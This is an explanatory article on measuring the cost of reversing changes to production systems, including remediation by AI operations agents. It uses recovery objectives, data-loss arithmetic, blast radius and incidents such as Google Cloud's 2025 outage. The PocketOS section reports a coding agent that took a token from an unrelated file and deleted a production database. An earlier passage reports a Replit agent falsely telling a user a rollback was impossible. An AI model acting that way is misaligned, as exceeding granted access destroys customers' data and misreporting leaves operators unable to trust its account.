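# Measuring undo cost with recovery objectives, blast radius and rollback drills

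## What undo cost is and what a measurement of it contains

Undo cost combines the time it takes to reverse a change to a running computer system, the data lost in the reversal, the service customers go without in the meantime, and the chance that the reversal fails. Engineers who run large online services have long dealt with it under other names, such as recovery time or rollback risk. It matters more now that companies let AI agents change production systems, which serve real customers. An agent can act on a wrong diagnosis within minutes of an alarm, and somebody then has to reverse what it did.

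### Remediation actions and the agents that choose them

A remediation action is a change to a live system intended to end a fault. A restart stops a program and starts it again, which clears whatever had gone wrong in its memory, along with any user sessions there. A traffic shift sends requests to other servers, and draining a group of servers means taking all traffic away from it. A failover switches the service to a standby copy of a component such as a database. Operators can also change a configuration value, roll software back to an earlier version, or delete something, such as old files that have filled a disk. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) limit their experimental agent to five named actions (restart, drain, traffic shift, rate limit and configuration rollback) because software can check a named action more easily than a free-form command.

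An AI operations agent is a language-model system that diagnoses infrastructure faults and can carry out repairs. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's agent, AI Operator. When it receives an alert, it runs several investigations in parallel, tests hypotheses about the cause, picks a mitigation and waits to see whether the alert clears. If the alert persists, it investigates again, and if it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident to a human. It handles minor incidents alone, but a human must approve its choice of mitigation in critical operations. AWS describes a pipeline with no human between plan and execution. One agent writes a mitigation plan, and a second takes the plan as its prompt and carries it out non-interactively, with permission to write files and run shell commands.

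The diagnosis behind the action is often unreliable. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling a cause from a correlation. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a case from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm fired. It had ruled out everything except a bug in production and a problem with capacity scaling, but those two call for different repairs. The agent had read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, so the engineer on call made the choice. An agent with permission to act would have had to pick one repair, and a wrong pick would have incurred that repair's undo cost.

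### A payments service with a suspect release

The running example is an invented payments service shared by 2,000 tenants, each of them a shop. The operators have divided it into 20 cells of 100 tenants each. A cell is an isolated copy of the service for a fixed group of tenants, so a fault in one need not reach the others. A new release goes live in all 20 cells. The release brings new code and rewrites the stored payment records into a new format. An hour later, errors begin to rise in two cells, and the operations agent proposes rolling back the release.

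The agent may be right, since a recent release is a likely cause, but eighteen cells are running the same release without trouble, so the cause could be specific to the other two. Somarouthu reports a similar incident that the Kiro team had a week before its Sunday alarm. It looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model until the agent traced 96.5% of the errors to two serving cells. The explanation that held up was uneven quotas between cells.

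### Rollback, restore and compensation

Reversing the payments release could take three kinds of work. A rollback returns software or configuration to its earlier version, so the operators would redeploy the previous code. The stored records would stay in the new format, which the old code may be unable to read. A restore rebuilds data from a saved copy, so the operators would load the copy of the payments database they took just before the release. The old code can read it, but that copy lacks every payment the shops have taken in the past hour. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. If the release charged some cards twice, the service can send refunds, but the cardholders have already seen the extra charge and it may have made a few of them overdrawn.

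Writers on AI agents often use "rollback" for all of this. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, count a bank's voiding of a fraudulent transaction as a rollback, and reserve compensation for harms with no practical undo, such as a physical injury. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines different things: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. The last is the rarest and matters most for infrastructure. Compensation has the longest history. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987 for databases. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the job fails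 partway, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

### Undo for system operators

The idea of treating reversal as something to engineer and measure owes much to recovery-oriented computing, a research programme at Berkeley and Stanford in the early 2000s. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that hardware, software and people will all fail whatever designers do, and that the effort should go into repair. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, put the case as a formula. Availability, the share of time a system works, is

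A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. Lengthening the first or shortening the second brings A closer to 1. The second has a practical advantage, which is that people can check it. Verifying a disk maker's figure of 120 years between failures takes many system-years of operation, whereas anyone with a clock can time a repair that lasts hours.

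In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) then built an undo function for an entire e-mail service. It works in three steps. Rewind returns all stored state, from the operating system up, to a moment before the damage. Repair lets the operator change anything, such as a faulty spam filter. Replay then runs the users' logged actions again on the repaired system, which preserves mail that arrived in between and that an ordinary restore from backup would lose. Sometimes replay produces a result that conflicts with what a user has already seen. For example, a message someone read yesterday may now be missing because the new filter caught it. The system cannot undo what the user saw, so it compensates, usually by placing a note in the mailbox that explains the change.

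In a test on a server with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took 590 seconds on average. The storage device's own snapshot restore took 8 seconds, but it destroyed every later snapshot, so an operator who had chosen the wrong moment could not go back. Much of the slower method's advantage was that operators could undo the undo. Replay took additional time. The system replayed about 8.8 user actions a second, and actions arrived at 6.7 a second at peak load, so half an hour of peak traffic would need roughly 23 minutes of replay. During the whole undo cycle, users could at best read their mailboxes, and delivery of new mail was delayed.

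### Why "reversible: yes or no" is too coarse

Some agents still use a yes-or-no rule for reversibility. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that classifies every countermeasure as reversible (isolating an e-mail, cutting a live session) or irreversible (wiping data, destroying a credential). The agent needs human authorization only for the irreversible ones. This rule is easy to enforce and blocks the worst cases, but it wrongly treats all permitted actions as equally easy to undo.

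The first component of undo cost is time. The snapshot restore above took 8 seconds. Fox put recovery time at hours for many commercial database products of the period, and at days for the longest recoveries. Even a recovery of two and a quarter hours takes about a thousand times as long as the snapshot restore, yet a yes-or-no label would mark both as reversible. These figures are old and come from different systems, but the reason for the spread still applies. Brown and Patterson found that their copying method took longer as the number of files grew, while the snapshot restore took 8 seconds however many users the system had.

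Data loss varies as widely. A service that copies its changes to a second site every minute can lose about a minute of data in a restore, while one that relies on a nightly backup can lose 1,440 minutes. The number of tenants affected ranges from one for a change to a single shop's settings in the payments service to 2,000 for a database restore in every cell.

Finer classes help up to a point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has four: actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that only compensation can offset, and actions with no remedy. It argues that once an agent has taken a compensable action, a better model or better planning cannot avoid the cost. Only better tools can lower it, such as an interface that offers a compensating call. The argument is true almost by definition, but it usefully corrects the hope that a cleverer agent will make undo cost small. However,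 the paper describes the cost of undoing actions with an exact inverse only as "typically small", which does not capture the thousandfold differences among them.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels and set a strict test for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write it back alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The payments release fails the last condition as soon as one cardholder opens a bank statement. An operator can learn from such a class what sort of reversal to expect, but not how long it will take or how many shops will notice.

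### The five fields of an undo-cost record

An undo-cost record supplies those figures for one action. It has five fields.

Recovery time is the time until a check confirms that the service is back in the required state. The measurement has to cover every step, and the record has to include when timing started, because diagnosis and approval can take longer than the reversal. Timing only the rewind of the mail store would give ten minutes for a job of more than half an hour. An organisation can compare its recovery time with its recovery time objective, the longest interruption it will accept.

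Data lost is the span of recent data, or the number of records, that the reversal destroys. It is easy to miss because the system can look perfect afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the agent's saved copy. The file matched its original state exactly, but the second writer's work was gone. A merge that compared the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of code changes follow one another quickly, rolling back to the last good version can also remove bug fixes and security patches made in between.

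The third field is the number of tenants or hosts that the reversal can harm, which may be more than the fault has harmed. In the payments service, the errors affect at most 200 shops, but a rollback in every cell affects all 2,000.

The undo failure rate is the share of attempted reversals that do not reach the required state within the time limit. Calculating it requires counting both attempts and failures, and for most actions there are few or no attempts.

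Residue is whatever remains after a successful reversal. It can be trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi dropped a table that an agent had created in SQLite, a small database program, an empty internal table remained. Residue can also be the main part of the undo cost. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an e-mail sent to the wrong person, who has read it. Delaying an action sometimes prevents residue. The undoable mail store held back its final notice of failed delivery, typically for four hours, so that an operator could correct a mistake before the sender reacted to it.

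A reversal is also an action, so it needs its own record. If the agent rolls back the payments release and the release turns out not to have caused the problem, someone must deploy it and convert the data again. The undo cost of this second reversal may differ from that of the first.

### Declared, estimated and measured values

The evidence behind a number in any of these fields can vary widely. A declared value is one that somebody has asserted in documentation, a tool's description or an agent's message. An estimated value comes from a calculation, a simulation or a judgement about similar cases. A measured value comes from carrying out the reversal, in a drill or a real incident, and recording the result.

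Declared values can overstate or understate how hard an action is to undo. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that the user tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Waghmare and Sufi found the opposite error when they tested their own registry, which lists 536 agent tools with a declared class for each. The registry listed a commit in Git, the version-control program, as exactly restorable, but the documented undo command did not bring back a merge that had been pending. They also had 148 of the declared classes reviewed, and the reviewer agreed with 75, rated 67 as harder to undo and rated six as easier. The reviewer was one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review can't establish which labels are correct, but it suggests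 how much two careful declarations can differ.

Cai and colleagues report both estimated and measured values. They scored how easily each type of action can be undone, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 30 hand-labelled recovery traces. Configuration rollback got 0.90, rate limiting 0.45, traffic shifting 0.30, draining 0.20 and restarting 0.10. They also injected five kinds of fault into a test application, 100 times each, and recorded how often a rollback succeeded after a repair had failed its health check. The rate was 55% when a language model acted directly, 62% with a fixed rulebook, 70% when the model could choose only from the named actions, and 90% with their full system, which simulates each action first. They report these rates by method and not by type of action, so the trials cannot confirm the 0.90 score for configuration rollback. They do show that rollback success depends on the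 procedure around an action as well as on the action.

For this reason each value also needs a date and a method. Systems change, and so does the load on them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that draining a cell may carry little risk on an ordinary day but a high risk during a regional peak. A time measured on a quiet test cluster last spring is weak evidence for a busy afternoon in December.

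When the agent makes its proposal, the record for reversing the payments release might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Field | Value | Standing | Date and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 10 minutes for the code, nothing known for the data | Declared | Operations manual, nine months old |
| Data lost | Up to 1 hour of payments if the operators restore the earlier copy | Estimated | Today, from the age of the copy |
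| Tenants affected | 200 for two cells, 2,000 for all | Estimated | Today, from the list of tenants per cell |
| Undo failure rate | Blank | None | No attempts on a release that changed stored data |
| Residue | Double charges that cardholders have already seen | Estimated | Today, from a sample of error logs |

No row comes from an actual attempt. The loss in the second row also grows during diagnosis, since each minute adds another minute of payments that a restore would destroy. A blank is the correct entry in the fourth row. No rollback of this kind has ever failed, but nobody has ever tried one, so 0% would be misleading.

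## Setting recovery time and recovery point figures for one action

Two fields of the undo-cost record, recovery time and data lost, have older counterparts in disaster planning. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable time from a disruption to restored service. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, stated as a span of time. An organisation chooses both objectives in advance, then measures the achieved recovery time and achieved recovery point in a drill or an incident. The achieved figures can be far worse. For example, a company with an RPO of five minutes still loses a day of data if yesterday's backup is the newest one that loads.

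### Definitions written for disasters

The standards differ in small ways that affect the numbers. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a guide from two international bodies of central banks and securities regulators, reproduces two sets of definitions. One is from SP 800-34, the contingency-planning guide of the US standards agency NIST, and the other is from ISO 22300, the vocabulary that accompanies the business continuity standard ISO 22301. NIST's RTO is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. ISO's RTO is the period within which the organisation resumes the activity. Under a note to the definition, this period must be shorter than the time the harm takes to become unacceptable, so ISO's RTO leaves a margin that NIST's does not.

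NIST's wording on the recovery point mixes the objective with the achieved value. The NIST definition that CPMI-IOSCO reproduces describes the RPO as the point to which an organisation *can* recover its data, given its most recent backup. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry drawn from the same guide, defines it as the point to which data *must* be recovered. Under the first definition, an organisation will always meet its RPO, because the figure only describes the backups it has.

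NIST also defines a separate limit, called work recovery time, for verifying systems and data after they resume. A team can therefore meet a NIST-style RTO before anyone has checked whether the restored data is right. Maximum tolerable downtime covers the whole outage, so it must be at least the sum of the RTO and the work recovery time. It usually also includes time to detect the problem and decide how to respond.

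All these measures assume a disaster to a whole service. CMS's *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, a guide from the US agency that runs Medicare, introduces them as parameters for "an identified disaster event". When a data centre burns down, people notice at once, the service stops accepting new data, and another fire soon afterwards is unlikely. A wrong remediation action may go unnoticed for an hour while customers keep using the service, and an agent that acts every day may cause several such errors in a month. The definitions still work for a single action, but someone has to work out new figures for it.

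### Five stages of recovery time

The recovery time for one action is the total time needed to notice the error, decide what to do, reverse the action, reload state and verify the result. State here means the stored data and working memory that the service needs before it can answer requests.

In the payments example, the operations manual gave 10 minutes for restoring the earlier code but no figure for the data. Suppose the release team adds 5 minutes for the data and declares 15 minutes for the whole reversal. The release went live at 14:00, and errors began to rise at 15:00. The operators estimate each stage separately. Their figures are again invented for this example.

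| Stage | Clock time | Minutes | Allowance in the declared 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing: an alarm fires | 15:00–15:04 | 4 | None |
| Deciding: someone approves the reversal | 15:04–15:07 | 3 | None |
| Executing: the old code goes back | 15:07–15:13 | 6 | 10 |
| Reloading state: the earlier database copy loads | 15:13–15:25 | 12 | 5 |
| Verifying: test payments go through | 15:25–15:30 | 5 | None |

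The total is 4 + 3 + 6 + 12 + 5 = 30 minutes, twice the declared figure. The team underestimated the two stages it considered by 3 minutes (18 instead of 15), and the stages it left out account for the other 12. People who declare a recovery time tend to picture the command they would run, so it helps to check which stages a figure covers before checking whether it is accurate.

Some of the estimates may be too low. Three minutes is quick for a decision, given that Amazon's Kiro team waited more than 13 minutes for its agent's diagnosis alone. Adding the stage times assumes that the stages run one after another. If the operators can load the database copy while they redeploy the code, only the longer of those two stages counts, and the total falls to 24 minutes. All of these values remain estimates until operators time the stages in a drill.

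### An objective for a single reversal

A disaster objective is set for a rare event, but reversals may be frequent, so a recovery time that is short by comparison may still be too long. If the payments company has an RTO of two hours for the loss of a data centre, this reversal's 30 minutes is a quarter of that.

One way to derive a suitable limit is to start from availability. Suppose the company promises its shops 99.9% in each 30-day month. The month has 43,200 minutes, so the service can be down for 43.2 of them. If the operators expect to reverse two of the agent's actions in a month, and the service is unusable throughout each recovery, then each may take at most

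43.2 / 2 = 21.6 minutes.

The declared 15 minutes would fit within this limit, but the estimated 30 would not, since two such reversals take an hour. The calculation leaves no time for outages with other causes, so a careful operator would set the objective lower still. It also counts an outage in two cells as if it affected every shop, which makes it too strict for small faults.

Based on the stage figures, faster approval could save 3 minutes at most. If the release kept a current copy of the records in the old format for its first day, the old code could start without reloading anything, and the total would fall to 18 minutes. This would require extra storage and some engineering work, but it would also avoid most of the data loss described below.

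### Reversing a change and recovering the service

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows that service can return long after a reversal is complete. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control and released the new code region by region. The faulty code never ran during that release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

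At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region, then restarted and crashed again. Engineers were working on the incident within 2 minutes and identified the cause within 10. The feature's off-switch, which Google calls a "red-button", was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40.

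Smaller regions began to recover at that point. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The tasks lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each task wait a random and increasingly long time before trying again. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Google says full recovery there took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) describes this as a classic case of saturation, meaning that demand exceeds what a component can handle.

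Other accounts of the same incident give longer times. In a shorter report the day after the outage, Google (2025) put the start at 10:49, the mitigation of every region except us-central1 at 12:48 and the end at 13:49, a duration of three hours. Several products had backlogs for up to another hour, and a few took longer. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, lists the incident as open for 7 hours 27 minutes. An engineer could therefore justify a reversal time of 40 minutes, two hours, three hours or more than seven, depending mostly on where the count stops. For customers in us-central1, the reversal itself took up at most about a quarter of the outage.

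The payments service has a similar risk in the 12 minutes for reloading state. If all 20 cells restart together and read from one shared database, they may overload it, as Google's tasks did. Timing the reload on one cell would not reveal this. Restarting the cells in small groups lowers the risk but lengthens recovery, as slowing the restarts did in us-central1.

The outage also made it harder for many customers to notice the problem. Google's public status page depended on the failed systems, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. The 4-minute figure for noticing in the payments example holds only if the alarm runs on systems the action cannot break.

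### How much data a snapshot can lose

A snapshot is a copy of stored data as it stood at one moment. An operator who takes hourly snapshots can lose more than an hour of data, because each snapshot takes time to complete and nobody can restore from an unfinished one.

Suppose each snapshot starts on the hour, captures the data as it stood at that moment and takes 10 minutes to finish. The 13:00 snapshot becomes usable at 13:10, and the 14:00 snapshot at 14:10. If the database fails just before 14:10, the newest usable copy dates from 13:00, and the operators lose almost 70 minutes of data. The general rule is

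largest loss = interval between snapshots + time to complete one = 60 + 10 = 70 minutes.

The smallest loss is 10 minutes, for a failure just after a snapshot finishes. If failures are equally likely at any time, the average loss is 40 minutes. To keep the largest loss within an hour, the operators would have to start a snapshot every 50 minutes. The rule also assumes that every snapshot succeeds, and one failed snapshot adds another hour to the loss.

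*A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) shows how far the achieved recovery point can fall behind the schedule. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was repairing a copy of the production database and cleared a data directory by mistake. He noticed within a second or two, but several of the company's backup systems turned out to be unusable, and the company restored from a snapshot made six hours earlier for a test environment. Noticing quickly didn't help, because the age of that snapshot had already determined most of the loss.

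### Writes made after a wrong action

The snapshot rule counts backwards from the moment of failure, which is correct when the failure also stops the service. After a wrong action the service often continues to run, and customers continue to add data. A restore discards those later writes too, so the loss has two parts:

data lost = age of the clean copy when the action ran + time from the action until new writes stop.

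The payments operators took their copy just before the release at 14:00, so the first part is close to zero, and so is their recovery point by the disaster definition. But the service kept taking payments. If the operators stop new ones when they approve the reversal at 15:07, a restore deletes 67 minutes of payments from the shops' records, even though the cardholders have still paid. If each of the 2,000 shops takes a payment every ten minutes, that is 200 a minute, or 13,400 in all.

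Recovery time is measured from 15:00, when errors appeared, and data loss from 14:00, when the release went live. If nobody notices an error until the next morning, the recovery time could still be 30 minutes, but the data loss could be 18 hours.

If the operators had relied on hourly snapshots alone, the clean copy could have been up to 60 minutes old when the release went live, bringing the total data loss to as much as 127 minutes. The 10 minutes needed to complete a snapshot don't count toward this total, because any snapshot started before the release would have finished long before it was needed. More frequent snapshots would reduce only the 60-minute part of the loss. Late discovery can also leave no clean copy. If the operators keep the last 24 hourly snapshots and find the error after 25 hours, every copy they have contains the damage.

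Continuous copying to a second site protects well against the loss of a building, since the second site is at most seconds or minutes behind. But it also copies harmful changes, as happened when Google's blank policy fields were copied worldwide. An RPO of one minute based on such copying is therefore accurate for a fire but may be meaningless for a bad release.

Operators can limit the loss in several ways. They can stop new writes as soon as the alarm fires, which in the example preserves three minutes of payments but adds three minutes of lost service. They can keep a log of later writes and replay it after the restore, as Brown and Patterson's mail store did. They can also leave the live data in place and correct only the damaged records. CPMI-IOSCO calls this last approach "fixing forward" and calls a full return to a trusted copy "fixing backward". Fixing forward preserves the later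 writes, but operators must know which records are wrong, and the service runs on partly untrusted data in the meantime. CPMI-IOSCO considers it mainly when the damage is limited. For the payments release, operators would have to convert the new records back into the old format, which could preserve all 13,400 payments if the conversion works.

### What financial regulators require and test

Financial regulators have set the best-known recovery time. Their international principles, published in 2012, apply to financial market infrastructures, which are the payment systems, clearing houses and similar bodies through which banks settle what they owe each other. Each must have a plan designed to resume critical systems within two hours of a disruption and finish settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. It must also test the plan regularly.

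CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) examined how 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions apply these principles. Almost all said that their plans met the two-hour expectation. The assessors doubted this, and it was their one "serious issue of concern". A few infrastructures had objectives of three or four hours. A small number had no alternative way to process urgent transactions, and some of those that did have one relied entirely on paper. Most had their backup site within 25 kilometres of the main one. At least one explained that the short distance let staff travel between the sites within two hours, but it also means that the same flood or transport failure could affect both.

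The assessment acknowledges as a weakness that it rests on a voluntary, anonymised questionnaire and that the assessors did not ask for policy documents. In an undo-cost record, "almost all meet two hours" is therefore a declared value. The doubts are better founded than the assurance because they come from details that the infrastructures volunteered against their own interest, but they don't establish how long any infrastructure would take to recover.

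The answers on data show the same gap between recovering from a site failure and recovering from damaged data. Almost all the infrastructures said they had recovery point objectives consistent with the two-hour target, and some put theirs at two minutes or less because they copy data continuously. At least one conceded that it could not fully reconcile its records with those of its members within two hours. Many can replay transactions after a restore, though at least one depends on its members to resend their instructions.

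A second survey, CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022), asked 37 infrastructures about cyber attacks. A small number had not yet developed plans to meet the two-hour target, and another small number knew their plans would miss it in an extreme attack. Many others identified no scenario in which they would miss it, but the assessors suspected that some had imagined milder attacks. A significant majority said they do not test the integrity of their backup data after a significant change to their systems. The payments release is such a change because it altered the format of the stored records, so an earlier test of the backups is poor evidence that the next copy will load.

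The 2026 CPMI-IOSCO guide is more cautious about speed, warning that an infrastructure that resumes within two hours of an attack may return to the same vulnerable state. It makes two-hour resumption conditional on data integrity, and advises finding a "golden point", the last state known to be uncorrupted, and reconciling from there. It also suggests preparing for cases where the two-hour target cannot be met. The same conflict between speed and safety arises on a smaller scale when an agent reverses a change, since a team under pressure to meet an RTO will be tempted to skip the 5 minutes of verification.

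The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers a much wider group, including banks and insurers. Article 12 requires firms to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking into account how critical it is, and to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. A firm that restores backups on its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the source. After an incident, it must check the recovered data, with reconciliations where necessary. The article doesn't specify a number of hours, and its objectives apply to whole business functions, so a firm could comply fully and still have no figure for reversing one release.

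### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. A coding agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote before the data was recovered, describes the deletion. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it met a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

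Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The company restored it, and customers could work again, but three months of bookings and new accounts were missing. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but still existed in the separate payment system, which continued to bill them.

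Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the eventual restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Those 30 minutes are a fair measure of the execution stage, but the achieved recovery time was over 30 hours. Nearly all of that time was spent finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could use it. Crane had noticed the deletion quickly and alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes.

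Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's own account of the recovery. Besides the backups that customers configure, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another location in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, and it used these to recover the data. The agent's command had also deleted the backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable in the customer's control panel. The undo cost of deleting a volume depended heavily on how the command was sent. A person who used the control panel had 48 hours to change their mind, whereas the older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and to the backups.

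The account leaves the achieved recovery point uncertain. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports a restoration "apparently in full". Neither gives the age of the offsite copy, so the loss may have been zero or some hours. Abdelwahab also doesn't explain what happened to the bookings that customers entered into the three-month-old database over the weekend, which a second restore could have overwritten. For an undo-cost record, "all" is a declared value. The claim is plausible because Crane confirmed the recovery, but nobody has published a count of records from before the deletion and after the recovery.

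Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later asked for the same rescue in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after running a command inside the database that erased its tables. The customer was told that deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure, which has safeguards, while a command inside the database is an ordinary user action, which Railway cannot reverse unless the customer has made backups. The reply does not explain why an offsite copy from before the command could not have helped. The customer had read Abdelwahab's article as a promise that such copies covered every database, and was left trying to reconstruct the data from the database's own log of changes.

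## Counting the tenants and hosts an action and its reversal can affect

The third field of an undo-cost record is the blast radius, which is the set of tenants, hosts or services that an action or its reversal can harm. A host is a physical or virtual machine that runs part of the service. The size of the blast radius depends on what the operator counts. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, it harmed only one of Railway's tenants, but it also harmed every car-rental company that relied on that tenant.

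### What to count

Operators can count hosts, tenants, requests, revenue or critical users, and the same actions may rank differently depending on the unit. Suppose the payments service handles 200 payments a minute. One supermarket chain accounts for 60, and the other 1,999 shops share the remaining 140 evenly. Twelve of those shops are pharmacies, where a failed payment could leave someone without medicine. The table gives invented counts for four actions an agent might propose.

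| Action | Hosts changed | Tenants affected | Payments at risk per minute | Pharmacies unable to take payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the reporting servers | 30 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart one ordinary cell | 10 | 100 | 7 | 1 |
| Change the supermarket chain's settings | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Switch off the prescription-charge feature | 0 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The restart of the reporting servers affects the most hosts and the most tenants, although every shop can go on selling. The change to a single tenant's settings affects the most payments, and the action that puts about one payment a minute at risk affects the most pharmacies. Ranking the actions by revenue would probably give the same order as ranking them by payments, unless some shops sell much more expensive goods than others. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), which models the losses of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms,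 notes that the harm from an interruption of a given length depends heavily on a firm's sector and size.

A sensible record includes the number of tenants, one measure of use such as payments per minute, and a separate list of critical users, because they can't be identified from a total. Requests and payments also vary with the time of day, so a count taken at 3 a.m. is a poor estimate of the count at noon. None of these units includes duration. A fault that stops 100 shops for 30 minutes causes a loss of 3,000 shop-minutes, which is less than the 4,000 lost when a fault stops all 2,000 shops for two minutes.

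### One count for the action, another for its reversal

Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes the payment records of one shop, which is a single tenant. If the operators have only a backup of the cell's whole database, restoring it returns all 100 shops in the cell to their state at the time of the backup. If the operators can only restore all 20 cells together, the restore affects 2,000 shops.

In April 2022, a faulty deletion cut off 775 customers of Atlassian, which makes work-tracking software. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, attributes the slow recovery to the storage, which many customers shared. Engineers had to merge each affected customer's backup into it. Loading an old copy of the shared storage would presumably have been simpler, but it would have erased unaffected customers' recent work. According to Atlassian, more than 99.6% of its customers worked without disruption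 during the restoration, and nobody lost more than five minutes of data. The first customers got their products back after about three days and the last after about two weeks.

Atlassian in effect accepted a longer recovery time in return for a smaller blast radius. Both figures in a record must therefore come from the same procedure, because combining the small count of a careful merge with the short time of a bulk restore would describe a reversal that nobody can carry out. Atlassian (2022) later committed to "soft deletes", which hide data for a period before erasing it. Operators can reverse a soft delete for one customer by making that customer's data visible again.

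### Limits built into the architecture

An operator can obtain these counts from the architecture, from a map of dependencies, from simulation, or by observing staged rollouts and past incidents. The architecture gives the simplest arithmetic. If a service spreads n tenants evenly over c cells, an action confined to one cell reaches

n / c = 2,000 / 20 = 100 tenants,

or 5% of them. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the bulkheads of a ship, which keep a breach in the hull from flooding every compartment. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* lists unlimited growth of cells among the common mistakes. If the payments company put every new shop into its newest cell until that cell held 500, a fault there would reach 500 shops, whatever the average. The operator should therefore count from the current list of tenants.

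The limit also fails for anything the cells share. The suspect release went live in all 20 cells, so dividing the system into cells did not contain it. Nor would it contain a fault in a shared login service or backup store.

Shuffle sharding limits how far tenants overlap on shared machines. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases. If every worker serves every tenant, one tenant whose requests crash the software can bring down all eight, because the traffic moves on to the next worker each time. Four fixed pairs of workers would confine the damage to one pair and a quarter of the tenants. Shuffle sharding instead assigns each tenant one of all the possible pairs, of which there are

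(8 × 7) / 2 = 28.

If one pair fails, the tenants fall into three groups. The last column assumes 2,000 tenants spread evenly over the 28 pairs.

| Workers shared with the failed pair | Number of pairs | Calculation | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | The failed pair itself | About 71 |
| One | 12 | 2 failed workers × 6 healthy ones | About 857 |
| None | 15 | (6 × 5) / 2 | About 1,071 |

About 71 tenants lose service, compared with 500 under fixed pairs. The 857 in the middle row keep their service only if their software retries on the healthy worker and that worker has spare capacity. The six healthy workers now carry the traffic of 27 of the 28 pairs, or 27/28 ÷ 6 = 16.1% of the total each, up from 12.5% before the failure. This raises the load on each by 29%, so workers that were already at 80% of capacity would exceed their limit, and the fault could then spread to every tenant.

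Adding workers makes the overlap much smaller. Route 53, Amazon's service for translating domain names into network addresses, gives each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual name servers. There are about 730 billion possible sets of four, and AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

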